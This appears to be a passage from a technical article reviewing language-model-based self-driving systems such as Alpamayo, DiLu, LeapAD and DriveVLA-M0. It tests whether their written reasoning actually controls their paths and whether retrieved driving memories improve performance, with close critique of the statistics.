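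| Edit | AutoVLA | ORION | Alpamayo-R1 | Alpamayo 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the text | 0.67 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.01 |
| Replace it with meaningless filler | 0.44 | 0.19 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| Insert a decision from another scene | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.48 |
| Rewrite the decision, e.g. left to right | 0.26 | −0.02 | 0.48 | 0.64 |
| Negate the decision | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Blank the cameras | 2.58 | 2.41 | 3.24 | 3.28 |

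AutoVLA and ORION reacted more to the loss of the text than to most changes in its meaning. Alpamayo 1.5, tested on recordings of real roads, did the opposite, which agrees with the results from CARLA. But a false decision in the text moved its path only a fifth as far as blanking the cameras did. This is not necessarily a fault, since a safe driver should give more weight to the road than to a false sentence.

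Alpamayo 1.5's training included reinforcement learning, whereas Manalu and colleagues say the Alpamayo-R1 they tested had only supervised training. The difference between the two models suggests that rewarding agreement can strengthen the text's influence. But according to Nguyen and colleagues, Alpamayo 1.5 also had a stronger language model and more training data, so the reward may not explain the whole difference.

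Manalu and colleagues also erased from the images the object that a model had given as its reason, such as a stopped truck, and ran the model again. The new text never described the erased object as present. This is good evidence that the text depended on the images, but the new path did not always match the manoeuvre that the new text described.

Finally, they checked unedited outputs in which the text called for a move to the left or right. AutoVLA's path ended on the stated side in 66 of 74 scenes. Alpamayo 1.5's did so in 71 of 155 and Alpamayo-R1's in 59 of 121, both no better than chance.

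The coin-toss figures probably exaggerate the problem. *Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) describes a case where Alpamayo 1.5 produced a written plan to nudge left around a rubbish bin and a path that ended 6.6 metres to the right. The road bent right, and the car did move left within its lane. A test that checks only which side the path ends on would count this as a contradiction.

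### Using contradictions as a warning

Yu and colleagues had reviewers judge 150 pairs of explanation and path from Alpamayo 1.5, taking the road's shape into account. The reviewers rejected 50 of the explanations, mostly for describing something the images did not support, such as a vehicle ahead that was really in the next lane. The explanations were sound in 61 of 75 cases of lane keeping but only 16 of 42 lane changes. Of the 100 sound explanations, 26 did not match the path, so just under half of the outputs had both a sound explanation and a matching path.

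A mismatch can still be a warning. Seven of the 26 mismatched paths were unsafe, compared with two of the 74 matching ones. The best automatic checker, which used a language model and a detailed map, flagged seven of the nine unsafe paths but also 18 of the 91 safe ones.

Alpamayo 1.5 makes ten plans a second in this set-up, so a false-alarm rate of 20% could mean constant interruptions, although ordinary driving might produce fewer false alarms than these varied scenes. People had also removed the unsound texts before the test, and a moving car would not have that help.

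Foutter and colleagues tried to prevent the mismatches through training. They had found that reinforcement learning often improved Alpamayo's paths while its reasoning stayed the same or got worse. They therefore trained a critic, Pinocchio, to check five links: scene to description, description to justification, justification to decision, decision to path, and justification directly to path. They rewarded their driving model for passing these checks as well as for an accurate path.

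| Reward used in training | Outputs passing all five checks | Average path error |
|---|---|---|
| None (supervised training only) | 27.7% | 6.12 m |
| Path accuracy | 43.4% | 4.17 m |
| Path accuracy and similarity to expert reasoning | 57.5% | 4.28 m |
| Path accuracy and Pinocchio | 61.4% | 4.32 m |

These results are for German roads, after training on American ones. Google's Gemini model both judged the outputs and labelled Pinocchio's training data, which may have favoured the last method.

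The researchers then used an image generator to add hazards, such as a fire or a falling cyclist, to 66 scenes. The model trained with Pinocchio responded properly in both text and path in 7.6% of them (about five scenes), against 4.6% (about three) for Alpamayo 1.5. They describe this difference of about two scenes as a 1.6-fold improvement.

Foutter and colleagues also acknowledge that an explanation can pass every check without being faithful. A model could calculate its path in a way the explanation doesn't describe and still write text that fits.

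### Easier to read or easier to inspect?

A language-model driver is easier to read and somewhat easier to inspect, because anyone can rewrite a sentence and see whether the path changes. Jeon and colleagues had to train probes before they could make a similar change inside networks without text. But each model needs its own test, since the same kind of text had a meaningful effect in Alpamayo 1.5 and a meaningless one in ORION. DiLu's written reasoning also needs testing before anyone treats it as the cause of the driver's actions.

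The text is therefore most useful to an engineer who can edit it and rerun the scene. A passenger or a court usually has only the sentence the car produced at the time, which may match the car's path but still leave out the real cause.

Designers could make the text faithful by calculating the path from the text alone. The text would then have to contain everything that matters, including exact distances and the cyclist's glance over the shoulder. Modular systems already lose this kind of detail between perception and planning. Alpamayo avoids this loss by calculating the path from the images as well as the text, but the images can then determine the path whatever the text contains.

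## How does DiLu drive with a language model and a memory?

DiLu drives a simulated car using a general language model, GPT-3.5, and a memory of written examples instead of a driving network. For each decision, the language model receives a description of the traffic and the most similar examples from memory, writes out its reasoning, and ends with one of five commands. The model's weights never change, so DiLu stores what it learns from its drives in the memory as text that people can read.

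### An earlier driver with tools

Two months earlier, several of the same researchers had tried a simpler version of the idea. *Drive Like a Human* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2023) connected GPT-3.5 to Highway-env, a basic motorway simulator. GPT-3.5 could call small programs, or tools, that listed the actions open to the car and checked whether each was safe. In one example, the tools showed that speeding up might cause a collision but keeping speed or moving left was safe. GPT-3.5 chose to move left because the traffic there was faster.

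GPT-3.5 completed over 60% of its drives without examples or further training. Fu and colleagues do not give the number of drives or the density of the traffic, so the figure is hard to interpret. The tools also checked each action for danger, which means ordinary code contributed to the result that the researchers credit to common sense.

They tested common sense more directly with two photographs of a pickup truck carrying traffic cones. A separate model described each picture in words, and GPT-3.5 judged the danger from the description. GPT-3.5 advised against slowing down when all the cones were on the truck, but advised slowing down and keeping a distance when some were also on the road. Two hand-picked pictures are only a demonstration. Still, a driving model that had learned to react to cones wherever they appear, much as PlanT 2.0 did, would probably get the first picture wrong.

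### One decision on the motorway

DiLu also drives in Highway-env, but without the safety-checking tools. Suppose its car is 400 metres along a four-lane motorway, in one of the middle lanes, at 24 metres per second. Car A is in the same lane at 428 metres and travelling at 20 metres per second. Two other cars are alongside, one in each neighbouring lane. DiLu then goes through six steps:

1. A program reads the position, speed and acceleration of the nearby vehicles from the simulator and puts them into standard sentences.
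2. An embedding model turns this description into a vector, a long list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar vectors.
3. A database finds the stored scenes whose vectors are closest to the new one. It returns one, three or five of them, depending on the setting, each with the reasoning and decision that suited it.
4. DiLu writes a prompt, which is the text that GPT-3.5 receives. It contains fixed instructions, the retrieved memories, the new description, the available actions and an intention. The default intention is to drive safely and avoid collisions.
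5. GPT-3.5 reasons through the options in writing. Car A is 428 − 400 = 28 metres ahead and 4 metres per second slower, so the gap would close in 7 seconds. Both neighbouring lanes are occupied, so the car should slow down.
6. GPT-3.5 ends with the number of an action: speed up, keep speed, slow down, move left or move right. Here it outputs 4, for slowing down. The simulator moves on by one second, and the process starts again.

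The third step assumes that similar descriptions call for similar actions. That assumption can fail. If Car A were at 408 metres instead of 428, only one digit of the description would change, but the gap would close in two seconds instead of seven. Retrieved memories can also disagree. In one prompt that Wen and colleagues reproduce, the car keeps its speed in two of the memories and slows down in the third.

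A person can redirect the car by changing the intention, without retraining. In one example, the researchers changed it to reaching the rightmost lane to leave the motorway. GPT-3.5 moved the car right, although its reasoning had shown that the car could stay in its lane. Its output described the move as safe, but also listed the next car in the new lane as 36.2 metres ahead and 7.62 metres per second slower. If neither car changed speed, they would collide in less than five seconds.

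Another published example contains plain arithmetic errors. GPT-3.5 wrote that 29.55 metres was more than its preferred distance of 30, and it gave a speed difference of 0.27 metres per second as 1.27. A reader can catch such mistakes in the text, which is an advantage over a network that outputs only a path. However, Wen and colleagues assumed that the written reasoning explained the action. They did not edit the text to see whether the action changed, a test that other researchers later ran on ORION and Alpamayo.

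### GPT-4 corrects a crash

DiLu updates its memory after each drive. If the car finishes safely, DiLu stores a few key decisions unchanged. If it crashes, DiLu gives GPT-4, a stronger OpenAI model, the scene where the mistake happened and GPT-3.5's reasoning. It prompts GPT-4 to explain the error, correct the decision and suggest how to avoid similar mistakes.

Wen and colleagues give an example in which GPT-3.5 was driving a car at 19.34 metres per second. One car was about 51 metres ahead in the same lane, and another was 0.34 metres ahead in the lane to the right. GPT-3.5 described the distance to the second car as appropriate, moved right and hit it.

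GPT-4 found the mistake. It calculated a gap of 0.34 metres, divided it by the speed difference of 1.52 metres per second to get 0.22 seconds, and concluded that there was no time to change lanes. It decided to slow down instead. DiLu stored the scene with the new reasoning to use when a similar description comes up.

This correction would have prevented the crash, but it is not a very good driving lesson. Cars are several metres long, so two cars whose positions differ by 0.34 metres are side by side, and the time to collision is irrelevant. GPT-4 also repeated GPT-3.5's argument that the car should not keep its speed because it would gradually catch up with the one ahead. The car ahead was 50.79 metres away and only 1.15 metres per second slower, so catching up would have taken 44 seconds. The car could safely have kept its speed for the time being, but the stored example recommends braking.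 DiLu does not rerun the scene to compare the new decision with the alternatives.

The procedure resembles DAgger, in which an expert supplies the right action when a learner gets into trouble. In DiLu, GPT-4 replaces the expert, and its answer goes into the memory instead of the network's weights. Fu and colleagues had used a human expert. When GPT-3.5 advised stopping for an oncoming car in a narrow lane, the expert replied that a driver would keep moving and edge to the left. This corrected excessive caution, whereas GPT-4's correction in the DiLu example added caution. GPT-3.5 stored the expert's answer with the case, and when two cars later met in an alley, it advised driving on.

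### What the memory contributed

A test drive lasts 30 seconds, with one decision a second, and its score is the number of steps before a collision. Wen and colleagues started the memory with five examples they wrote themselves, then let it grow to 20 and 40. They ran ten drives for each combination of memory size and number of retrieved examples.

Without any examples, GPT-3.5 never completed a drive, and its median score was below 5 steps. In this setting, its general knowledge alone was not enough to drive a car along a motorway for half a minute. With 40 memories, the median rose to 25 steps when DiLu retrieved one example per decision, 27 with three and 30 with five.

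It is less clear whether the examples taught GPT-3.5 lessons about traffic or mainly demonstrated a procedure of subtracting the positions, comparing the speeds and then checking each lane. *Drive Like a Human* gave GPT-3.5 such a procedure through its tools, which may be why it could drive without examples. Jia and Li (2026), in *When Does Experience Memory Help Closed-Loop LLM Driving Agents?*, add that the DiLu experiments varied how many memories were used but not which ones.

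Another test compared the two ways of adding memories. The researchers started with 20 entries and added 12 from successful drives, six from corrected mistakes, or both.

| Memory | Lowest | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 initial entries | 2 | 3 | 10 | 22 | 30 |
| With 12 successes | 3 | 7 | 24.5 | 29.3 | 30 |
| With 6 corrections | 4 | 7.75 | 21.5 | 30 | 30 |
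| With both | 5 | 7.8 | 24.5 | 30 | 30 |

Adding either successes or corrections to the memory helped, and six corrections raised the median nearly as much as 12 successes. But each addition also made the memory larger, and a larger memory had already led to better results in the first test. A fair comparison of the two kinds would need equal numbers of each. Adding both did not raise the median further, and about a quarter of the drives still ended in a crash within eight seconds.

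Wen and colleagues also built a 20-entry memory from CitySim, a dataset of real vehicle movements, and compared it with one of the same size from the simulator. DiLu drove better with the CitySim memory than with no memory, and its scores held up better in denser traffic than with the simulator memory. The researchers conclude that DiLu has potential for practical use. However, they tested the CitySim memory in the Highway-env simulator, so they were applying knowledge from real roads to a simulator, while a company would usually need to do the reverse.

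### DiLu against GRAD

The researchers compared DiLu with GRAD, a data-driven system published in 2022 that uses reinforcement learning and estimates where other vehicles will go. They trained GRAD only on a four-lane motorway with a traffic density of 2 (higher numbers mean more closely packed vehicles), and DiLu's 40 memories came from the same setting. They then tested both systems there and on two busier five-lane motorways. A drive was successful if the car went 30 steps without a collision.

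*Hybrid-Driving* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) later tested GPT-3.5 without DiLu's memory or the paper's additions in the same three settings, with 40 drives in each. The last column shows the results.

| Traffic | DiLu | GRAD | GPT-3.5 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four lanes, density 2 | 70% | 69% | 7.5% |
| Five lanes, density 2.5 | 65% | 47% | 12.5% |
| Five lanes, density 3 | 35% | 10% | 7.5% |

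DiLu and GRAD did equally well on the familiar road, and DiLu did better on the other two. Wen and colleagues write that DiLu kept a 35% success rate in the densest traffic while GRAD's performance dropped by 85%, but the first figure is a remaining success rate and the second is a relative drop. Measured the same way, DiLu's success rate fell by 50% and GRAD's by about 85%. DiLu's advantage is still considerable, though its memories did not fully protect it from the change.

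The advantage also depends on how many examples DiLu retrieves. In a separate test with 20 memories, moving to the densest traffic lowered the median from 30 steps to 23 when DiLu retrieved five examples. When it retrieved three, the median fell from 13 steps to 5, which is hardly better than driving without a memory.

GRAD trained with only one number of lanes and one traffic density, so its decline is good evidence that a reinforcement learner can overfit to a narrow setting. Developers can vary the training conditions, as Gigaflow's developers did. The comparison would be better evidence about data-driven driving in general if GRAD had trained on a range of motorways and then been tested on one outside that range.

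### How many drives?

Wen and colleagues report testing each setting on ten scenarios with different random seeds. If each scenario was one drive, DiLu's 70% success rate means seven successes out of ten. The exact 95% confidence interval is then 35% to 93%, so DiLu's true success rate could be far below or far above GRAD's 69%.

But ten single drives cannot produce a rate of 65% or 35%, because each drive is worth ten percentage points. The smallest number of drives that gives all three of DiLu's results exactly is 20, with 14, 13 and 7 successes. The researchers may have driven each scenario twice, but they do not explain the figures. With 20 independent drives, the interval would be 46% to 88% for the 70% result and 15% to 59% for the 35% result. Repeats of the same scenario are not fully independent, so even these intervals may be too narrow.

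Whether chance could explain the gap also depends on how many drives GRAD made. If its 10% in the densest setting also came from 20 drives, DiLu succeeded seven times and GRAD twice, and two equally good drivers would differ by at least that much about 13% of the time. If GRAD made many more drives, chance would be an unlikely explanation. Its rates of 69% and 47% suggest more than 20 drives, since neither is a multiple of 5%.

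A later rerun gives some support to DiLu's success rates. In *XMind*, Guo, Dai and colleagues (2026) ran DiLu with GPT-6 Astra, one of OpenAI's strongest models, for 90 drives in each of three settings. At density 2.5, DiLu succeeded in 70.0% of drives on four lanes and 73.3% on five. At density 3, it succeeded in 46.7% on five lanes. These figures are only somewhat higher than the original ones, despite three years of rapid progress in language models. However, the four-lane traffic was denser than in the original test, and the memories were new.

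In the densest traffic, a driver that used GPT-6 Astra without a memory succeeded in 50% of drives. This result and the rerun's are not directly comparable, because they come from different test drives and the driver without a memory received calculated risk levels that DiLu lacks. Still, together they make it doubtful that a strong model gains as much from DiLu's memory as GPT-3.5 did.

Even a true success rate of 70% would be poor driving. If the crash risk is constant, a 70% chance of driving for 30 seconds without a crash means one crash every 84 seconds on average. At 35%, it is one every 29 seconds.

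### Forty memories and 600,000 episodes

The most striking claim about DiLu is that with 40 memories it matched the performance of reinforcement learning trained on 600,000 episodes. It is uncertain whether that figure counts episodes or steps. The main text says episodes, and *RESPOND* (2025), a later paper on a similar system, repeats this and also reuses DiLu's published success rates. But an appendix to the DiLu paper says 600,000 action steps. If a step lasts one second, that is about 167 hours of driving, whereas 600,000 episodes of up to 30 steps could total 5,000 hours.

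The first number leaves out most of what DiLu learned from. GPT-3.5's training text would have included plenty about cars, distances and collisions, while GRAD started with nothing. DiLu also had five human-written examples and corrections from GPT-4, which had its own pretraining. Comparing a teenager's 20 hours of lessons with a network's whole training has the same weakness.

A company can adapt an existing language model to a new task without repeating the pretraining, and may need only a few dozen examples to do so. The DiLu results support this claim about adaptation, but they do not establish that a knowledge-driven system learns to drive from less data overall.

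DiLu and GRAD were also given different goals. DiLu was prompted to drive safely and avoid collisions, which is what the test measures. GRAD received 0.2 points for each step it survived, plus a speed bonus that rose from zero at 10 metres per second to 0.8 at 32. A car that drives at 10 for all 30 steps scores 30 × 0.2 = 6 points, while one that drives at 32 and crashes after ten steps scores 10 × (0.2 + 0.8) = 10. Training could therefore favour a fast driver that crashes over a slow one that doesn't. In many of its failures, GRAD braked too late and hit the car ahead. Wen and colleagues attribute these failures to a lack of human-like driving knowledge, but the reward may explain some of them.

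A success rate based only on collisions also favours slow driving. *Are LLMs The Way Forward?* (2025) reports that a basic reinforcement learner, tested in Highway-env with a different traffic setting, avoided collisions in 63% of drives after 20,000 training steps and 89% after 50,000. Over the same period, its speed score fell from 0.83 to 0.68 and it changed lanes half as often. In a merging test by Jia and Li, a program that always slowed down avoided collisions 98% of the time. Fu and colleagues had criticised similar behaviour in a learner that braked at the start, let the traffic pull away and then drove on an open road.

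The original DiLu results do not include speeds, so they cannot rule this out. The rerun with GPT-6 Astra makes it less likely, because DiLu averaged 13 to 15 metres per second, faster than two other language-model drivers that crashed less.

### What the motorway left out

DiLu is a privileged planner, so it doesn't have to detect other cars or estimate their distance. The test roads have no junctions, traffic lights, pedestrians or cyclists. DiLu only chooses among five actions, and other software handles the details of steering and braking. Most of the failures that researchers found in camera-based models could not occur in this test.

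Each decision took 5 to 10 seconds, including OpenAI's server response time. The simulator could pause during this delay, but a real car at 24 metres per second would travel 120 to 240 metres. In the scene with Car A, the gap would close in seven seconds, so the instruction to slow down might arrive after the collision. Faster models and hardware can shorten the delay. Wen and colleagues list the delay as a limitation, along with the false statements that GPT-3.5 still sometimes produced.

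The tests also included nothing like the truck about to lose its cargo, which Wen and colleagues used to motivate the project. DiLu's scene descriptions contain only road details and the positions, speeds and accelerations of vehicles. They would have listed a truck with a loose load like any other vehicle, so GPT-3.5 would have had no basis for keeping further back.

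## Does a memory of past driving help?

DiLu drove longer on the motorway without crashing as its memory grew. Researchers have since added memories to camera-based driving systems, and most report better driving. A controlled study in October 2026 found that such gains can disappear when the memory comes from other practice drives, and that irrelevant text in the prompt can produce similar gains.

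"Memory" has two meanings in this research. It can be a store of situations from earlier drives and how to handle them, such as how to pass a delivery van on a narrow street. It can also be a record of the last few seconds of the current drive, such as which car reached a junction first.

### Written examples for a small model

*Continuously Learning, Adapting, and Improving* (Mei, Ma and colleagues, 2024) extends DiLu's design to a car with cameras. In its system, LeapAD, a vision-language model describes the objects that matter, such as a red light 20 metres ahead. GPT-4 first drives around CARLA using these descriptions, and LeapAD stores each description with GPT-4's reasoning and its decision to accelerate, slow down, keep going or stop. The researchers then train a much smaller language model on the stored examples. This model makes decisions about five times as fast.

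The small model also uses the memory while it drives. LeapAD reduces the current description to each object's type, lane and distance, converts the result into a vector, and adds the three most similar examples to the prompt. After an accident, GPT-4 reviews the last ten stored moments and adds a corrected example to the memory.

On short routes in one CARLA town, LeapAD's driving score rose from 51.8 without a memory to 60.7 with 90 examples, 66.7 with 900 and 72.3 with 9,000. The small model had already trained on the whole memory, so the gain came from having relevant examples in the prompt when it made each decision. In a separate experiment, examples from other towns raised the score in the test town from 66.4 to 75.7, so LeapAD was not just reusing what GPT-4 had done on the same streets.

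A memory can also preserve bad lessons, as when GPT-4 taught DiLu to brake for a car it would not have reached for 44 seconds. *KoMA* (Jiang, Cai and colleagues, 2024) tries to filter these out. It runs several language-model drivers that share one memory, and it scores every decision for efficiency as well as safety, so needless braking would lose points even without a crash. It reviews decisions that scored badly or preceded a crash, and keeps the corrected versions only if they score well. Sharing a memory spreads useful experience quickly, but any bad lesson that passes the filter also reaches every driver.

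### Finding a similar scene

Most of these systems convert scenes into vectors and compare them by cosine similarity. For two vectors *a* and *b*, this is

*a* · *b* / (|*a*| |*b*|)

which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The systems differ mainly in what the vectors represent.

*MTRDrive* (Luo, Qian and colleagues, 2025) adds examples of past driving to the prompt of a vision-language model. It selects the examples with the most similar camera images, using CLIP, a network that learned to match pictures with captions. Each example contains a description of the scene, the reasoning, the decision and any tools the model used, such as an object detector. During training, the model earns 1 point for using an example correctly, 0.5 for correctly ignoring one and nothing otherwise, so it learns that a retrieved example may not apply.

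But similar images can require different actions. Two photographs of the same junction, for example, may differ only in the colour of the traffic light. *VLADriver-RAG* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares graphs rather than images. Each graph has nodes for the car, nearby vehicles, lanes, signs and signals, and links for relations such as "is ahead of" or "drives on". The similarity measure compares how these relations change over time, and allows for one scene unfolding faster than another. Calculating it for 800,000 stored scenes would take too long while driving, so a network learns to give similar graphs similar vectors. VLADriver-RAG retrieves the ten closest scenes and feeds them to the planner as vectors, along with the camera images.

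Xing, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *DriveVLA-M0*, store only failures, and they use the memory to change the planner's weights instead of its prompt:

1. Before the test, run the planner on recorded or synthetic scenes and score its paths by NAVSIM's rules. If a path scores below 0.5 out of 1, store the scene with the expert's path and the scores of the planner's other options.
2. During the test, convert the front camera image into one vector for the road layout and another for nearby vehicles. Look for stored failures with a similarity above 0.9.
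3. If there are any, train a small set of extra weights on the closest ones for three steps. Otherwise, keep the planner's original path.
4. Plan again with the adjusted weights, then reset them before the next scene.

The table compares each system with a version that does not consult a memory.

| System | Test and measure | Without retrieval | With retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeapAD | Short CARLA routes, driving score | 51.8 | 72.3 |
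| MTRDrive | NAVSIM scenes, correct plans | 79.6% | 82.6% |
| MTRDrive | Unfamiliar roadworks, correct plans | 17.3% | 33.5% |
| VLADriver-RAG | Bench2Drive, driving score | 85.1 | 89.1 |
| DriveVLA-M0 | NAVSIM, overall score | 91.0 | 92.3 |

The choice of similarity measure made a large difference. In VLADriver-RAG, retrieval by visual similarity raised the driving score only to 86.7. In DriveVLA-M0, retrieval by the vision-language model's own features lowered the score to 90.7, while retrieval by road layout alone raised it to 91.7. Loosening the similarity threshold from 0.9 to 0.7 lowered the score from 91.7 to 90.4 because the planner was learning from scenes that did not match.

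A very strict threshold of 0.99 also lowered the score, to 89.4. Xing and colleagues explain that few scenes then triggered any adjustment. But scenes without a match keep the original path, so the score should have stayed close to the original 91.0, and something else must have caused the drop.

### Near-duplicates and delay

Driving recordings contain many nearly identical moments. If a memory keeps them all, the three closest examples may be almost the same. DriveVLA-M0 checks for a similar entry before it stores a new one, which also keeps the memory small. But a filter like this can discard a scene worth keeping. DriveVLA-M0's vectors come from a network trained to map roads and vehicles, with no explicit training on the colour of traffic lights, so it may treat a red-light scene as a duplicate of a green-light one.

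Zhao and colleagues found that a larger database generally improved VLADriver-RAG's driving but took longer to search. DriveVLA-M0 searched 4,000 failures in 15 milliseconds on a data-centre processor. Planning took another 31 milliseconds, and each training step took 26 to update the weights. With three steps, the total is at least 125 milliseconds, during which a car at 24 metres per second travels 3 metres. In 2023, DiLu's calls to GPT-3.5 took 5 to 10 seconds, so delay is now a much smaller obstacle.

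### Ten memories instead of one

Jia and Li tested whether gains like these come from the lessons in the memory. They had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, handle merging traffic in Highway-env, the simulator DiLu used. The model made one decision a second. Each memory system first collected experience in eight practice drives. The researchers then froze the memories and tested every system on the same 100 new drives.

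The systems included their own reconstruction of DiLu's memory and TG-Mem, a memory they designed to store how the positions of vehicles change over several seconds. To check whether any long prompt would change the driving, they also tested a prompt with no memory but a long passage of irrelevant text. This filler matched the total amount of text that TG-Mem used for each decision, about 1,040 tokens (words or parts of words).

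The table gives the results for the first set of eight practice drives. The last column counts only drives that also finished in time, with an average speed at least 90% that of the driver without a memory.

| Added to the prompt | No collision | No collision and reasonably fast |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 51% | 40% |
| DiLu-style memory | 67% | 67% |
| TG-Mem | 66% | 45% |
| The car's last four observations | 75% | 31% |
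| Irrelevant text | 80% | 29% |

The last two rows make it hard to credit the stored lessons for the lower collision rate, because irrelevant text reduced collisions more. Without those rows, both memories would look successful.

They then repeated the test with nine more sets of eight practice drives, all collected in the same way. The DiLu-style memory avoided collisions in only 11% to 37% of drives, and TG-Mem in 8% to 48%. Each therefore did better than no memory with one set out of ten. If a memory were as likely to help as to harm, the chance of a result this poor would be

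(1 + 10) / 2¹⁰ = 11 / 1,024

or about 1%. On average, adding either memory lowered the success rate by about 20 percentage points. By chance, the first set was the best of the ten for both systems, and a study that had stopped there would have reported the opposite conclusion.

The DiLu-style memory gave more consistent results with 40 practice drives than with eight. It scored 54% and 60% on two sets, where the smaller versions had scored 67% and 28%. Neither result with 40 drives was clearly better than driving without a memory.

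### Why irrelevant text prevented crashes

The irrelevant text made GPT-4o-mini brake earlier. It chose to slow down in 45% of its early decisions, compared with 33% without the text. Early braking nearly always prevents a collision in this test. One 15-token sentence telling the model to drive defensively and slow down when unsure raised the success rate to 98%, matching the program that always slowed down. With that sentence, GPT-4o-mini slowed down in 99.9% of its decisions.

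Four fillers scored between 59% and 80%. Removing a note saying the text was safe to ignore lowered the score by 5 points for one kind of text and 24 for another. Jia and Li do not claim to know whether length, position or style matters most. Neither memory beat the best filler, but the lower-scoring fillers were not clearly better than the two memories.

The evidence for memory is stronger in the column for reasonably fast driving, where the DiLu-style memory scored 67% with the first set of practice drives and the irrelevant text scored only 29%. With that memory, the car drove slightly faster than it did without one and crashed less, though it followed other vehicles closely. But this advantage depended on the same lucky set. With each of the other nine sets, the DiLu-style memory avoided collisions in at most 37% of drives, so its score on the stricter measure must also be below the 40%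 that the driver without a memory achieved.

Another approach used a language model to condense the practice drives into at most eight written rules, which were included in every prompt. This removes the need to find similar scenes. Rulebooks from the first five sets of practice drives scored 97% to 98%, and the choice of drives seemed not to matter. Jia and Li then stated in advance what result would disprove this and tried five new sets, which scored 98%, 33%, 3%, 78% and 23%. The main effect of the successful rulebooks was to make the car slow down, and those from the first five sets scored zero on the stricter measure.

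### Two taps on the brake

Another test rewarded a useful memory and penalised constant caution. The car follows a vehicle that either drives normally or taps its brakes twice and then brakes hard a couple of seconds later. To succeed, the car has to avoid a crash and cover a set distance within a time limit. A hand-written program that knew which kind of vehicle it was following succeeded every time.

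None of the systems succeeded in any of the 20 dangerous drives. With one set of eight practice drives, the system with DiLu-style memory crashed in every dangerous drive and completed every harmless one. With another set, it ran out of time in all 40 drives. The stored drives changed how boldly GPT-4o-mini drove in general, but it did not learn from them to distinguish a dangerous lead vehicle from a harmless one.

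GPT-4o-mini had difficulty using relevant evidence as well as finding it. When the prompt contained the car's own recent observations, including both brake taps, the model avoided all 20 crashes but slowed down so much that it never reached the required distance.

### A faulty copy of a rival

A comparison between memories also depends on how well researchers reproduce other people's systems. An early version of Jia and Li's DiLu-style memory contained faults and avoided collisions in only 37.5% of drives, which made their own TG-Mem look much better. After they corrected the faults, the figure rose to 67% and the difference between the two memories disappeared.

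They also tried to reproduce RESPOND, which describes a scene as a grid of cells around the car. Their version matched only about half of the original's decisions, so they draw no conclusion about RESPOND from their version's poor score. Few studies report such checks, and a weak copy of an older system can easily make a new one look like an improvement.

### Conditions where memory helped

Apart from the lucky first set, memory helped in two situations, both tested with only 20 drives per condition. One was when decisions were infrequent. The DiLu-style memory raised the success rate by 40 percentage points at one decision every two seconds and by 16 at one per second, but lowered it by 30 at three per second. This is discouraging for real cars, which need to update their plans several times a second.

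The other test was following a vehicle in stop-and-go traffic. GPT-4o-mini avoided a collision in 45% of these drives without a memory and 95% with the DiLu-style memory. But the 95% fell to 10% with a different set of practice drives, and to 5% when the vehicle ahead stopped and started faster. A version that stored everything, instead of a selection, was more consistent, scoring 100%, 100% and 70% with three sets of practice drives. A short filler scored 80% here, so even that version had no reliable advantage. In the merging test, storing everything lowered the score from 67% to 49%.

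Memory did not help a stronger language model, Llama-3.3-70B, in stop-and-go traffic. It avoided a collision in all 20 drives without a memory, but in only 60% with TG-Mem, the same as with irrelevant text. Jia and Li also tested GPT-4o-mini on situations where another vehicle cuts in front of the car, recreated from German motorway recordings. It avoided a collision in 87.5% of them without a memory and in 77.5% to 82.5% with one, a difference that could be due to chance.

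These results come from a simple simulator and mostly from one small language model, so they do not rule out a benefit in richer traffic or for a model trained with its memory. But claims that memory helps need stronger evidence, because a gain measured with only one memory and no filler for comparison may have nothing to do with the lessons stored.

### Which earlier gains hold up?

The objection applies most directly to DiLu. Its original tests used the same simulator, had no filler and did not repeat each result with fresh sets of examples.

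These doubts apply less to LeapAD. Its memory held thousands of examples, and collections from two different sources each improved the driving. The car completed the short routes with and without retrieved examples, so the improvement did not come from standing still. But Mei and colleagues did not test irrelevant examples, and CARLA's driving score does not show whether the car drove more slowly.

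MTRDrive's result on roadworks is more doubtful than the doubled accuracy suggests. A plan counts as correct only if both the path and the change of speed match the reference. An earlier stage of the model, without memory or reinforcement learning, chose the right path in 48.6% of scenes, compared with 44.2% for the final system. The final system did better overall because it chose the right change of speed in 72.1% of scenes, compared with 27.5% for the earlier stage. If slowing down is often correct near roadworks, extra caution could explain some of that gain. Luo and colleagues did not test mismatched examples, which would have helped to show whether it did.

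VLADriver-RAG has a better control, a version with visual retrieval that searched a database of the same size, so the larger gain from graph retrieval probably reflects the choice of scenes. But the full system succeeded on only about eight more routes out of 220 than the version without retrieval, and the researchers report just one result for each version. A simpler training schedule reduced the full system's success rate from 70.4% to 67.0%, almost the same as the 66.6% without retrieval. About a fifth of the gain in driving score came from giving the planner a graph of the current scene, which is not a memory. TFv6, which has no store of past scenes, scored 94.5 on the same routes.

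Most of the objection does not apply to DriveVLA-M0. It adds no text to a prompt, and NAVSIM rewards progress, so constant braking would lower its score. When Xing and colleagues trained the planner on the same failures in the ordinary way, the score rose only from 91.0 to 91.2, compared with 92.3 when they adjusted the planner for each scene. Poorly matched failures lowered the score. The content of the memory therefore mattered, although the test did not continue the drive after the first plan.

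Even so, about 0.4 points of the 1.3-point gain came from smoother movement, and movement also became smoother when the retrieved scenes were poor matches. Expanding the memory to 10,000 cases with synthetic scenes raised the score to 94.1, but no experiment compared this with ordinary training on those scenes. SimScale, which introduced the method for generating them, had already improved planners through training alone.

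This success does not clearly favour knowledge-driven driving over data-driven driving. DriveVLA-M0 stores expert paths and learns from them by adjusting its weights, much as behaviour cloning does, but it chooses its training examples when it needs them.

### Notes from the last ten seconds

None of these stores can help a car remember who arrived first at an all-way stop, where drivers leave in the order they arrived. A camera-based model could keep all the recent images, but processing them takes a lot of computation. With four cameras each taking ten images a second, and 200 tokens per image, 0.4 seconds of video takes 3,200 tokens. Four seconds takes 32,000, and because the network compares tokens with one another, the computation for those comparisons grows a hundredfold.

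In *Vision-Language-Action Autonomous Driving Agent with Language-Based Memory*, Yan, Chen and colleagues (2026) replace the old images with short notes. Their system, AD-Memo, writes a note as part of its reasoning and receives it as input at later steps. In one example, AD-Memo's car and a car on the left are both stopped at a junction. The current images do not show which car should go first, but an earlier note records that the other car had arrived, so AD-Memo plans to wait.

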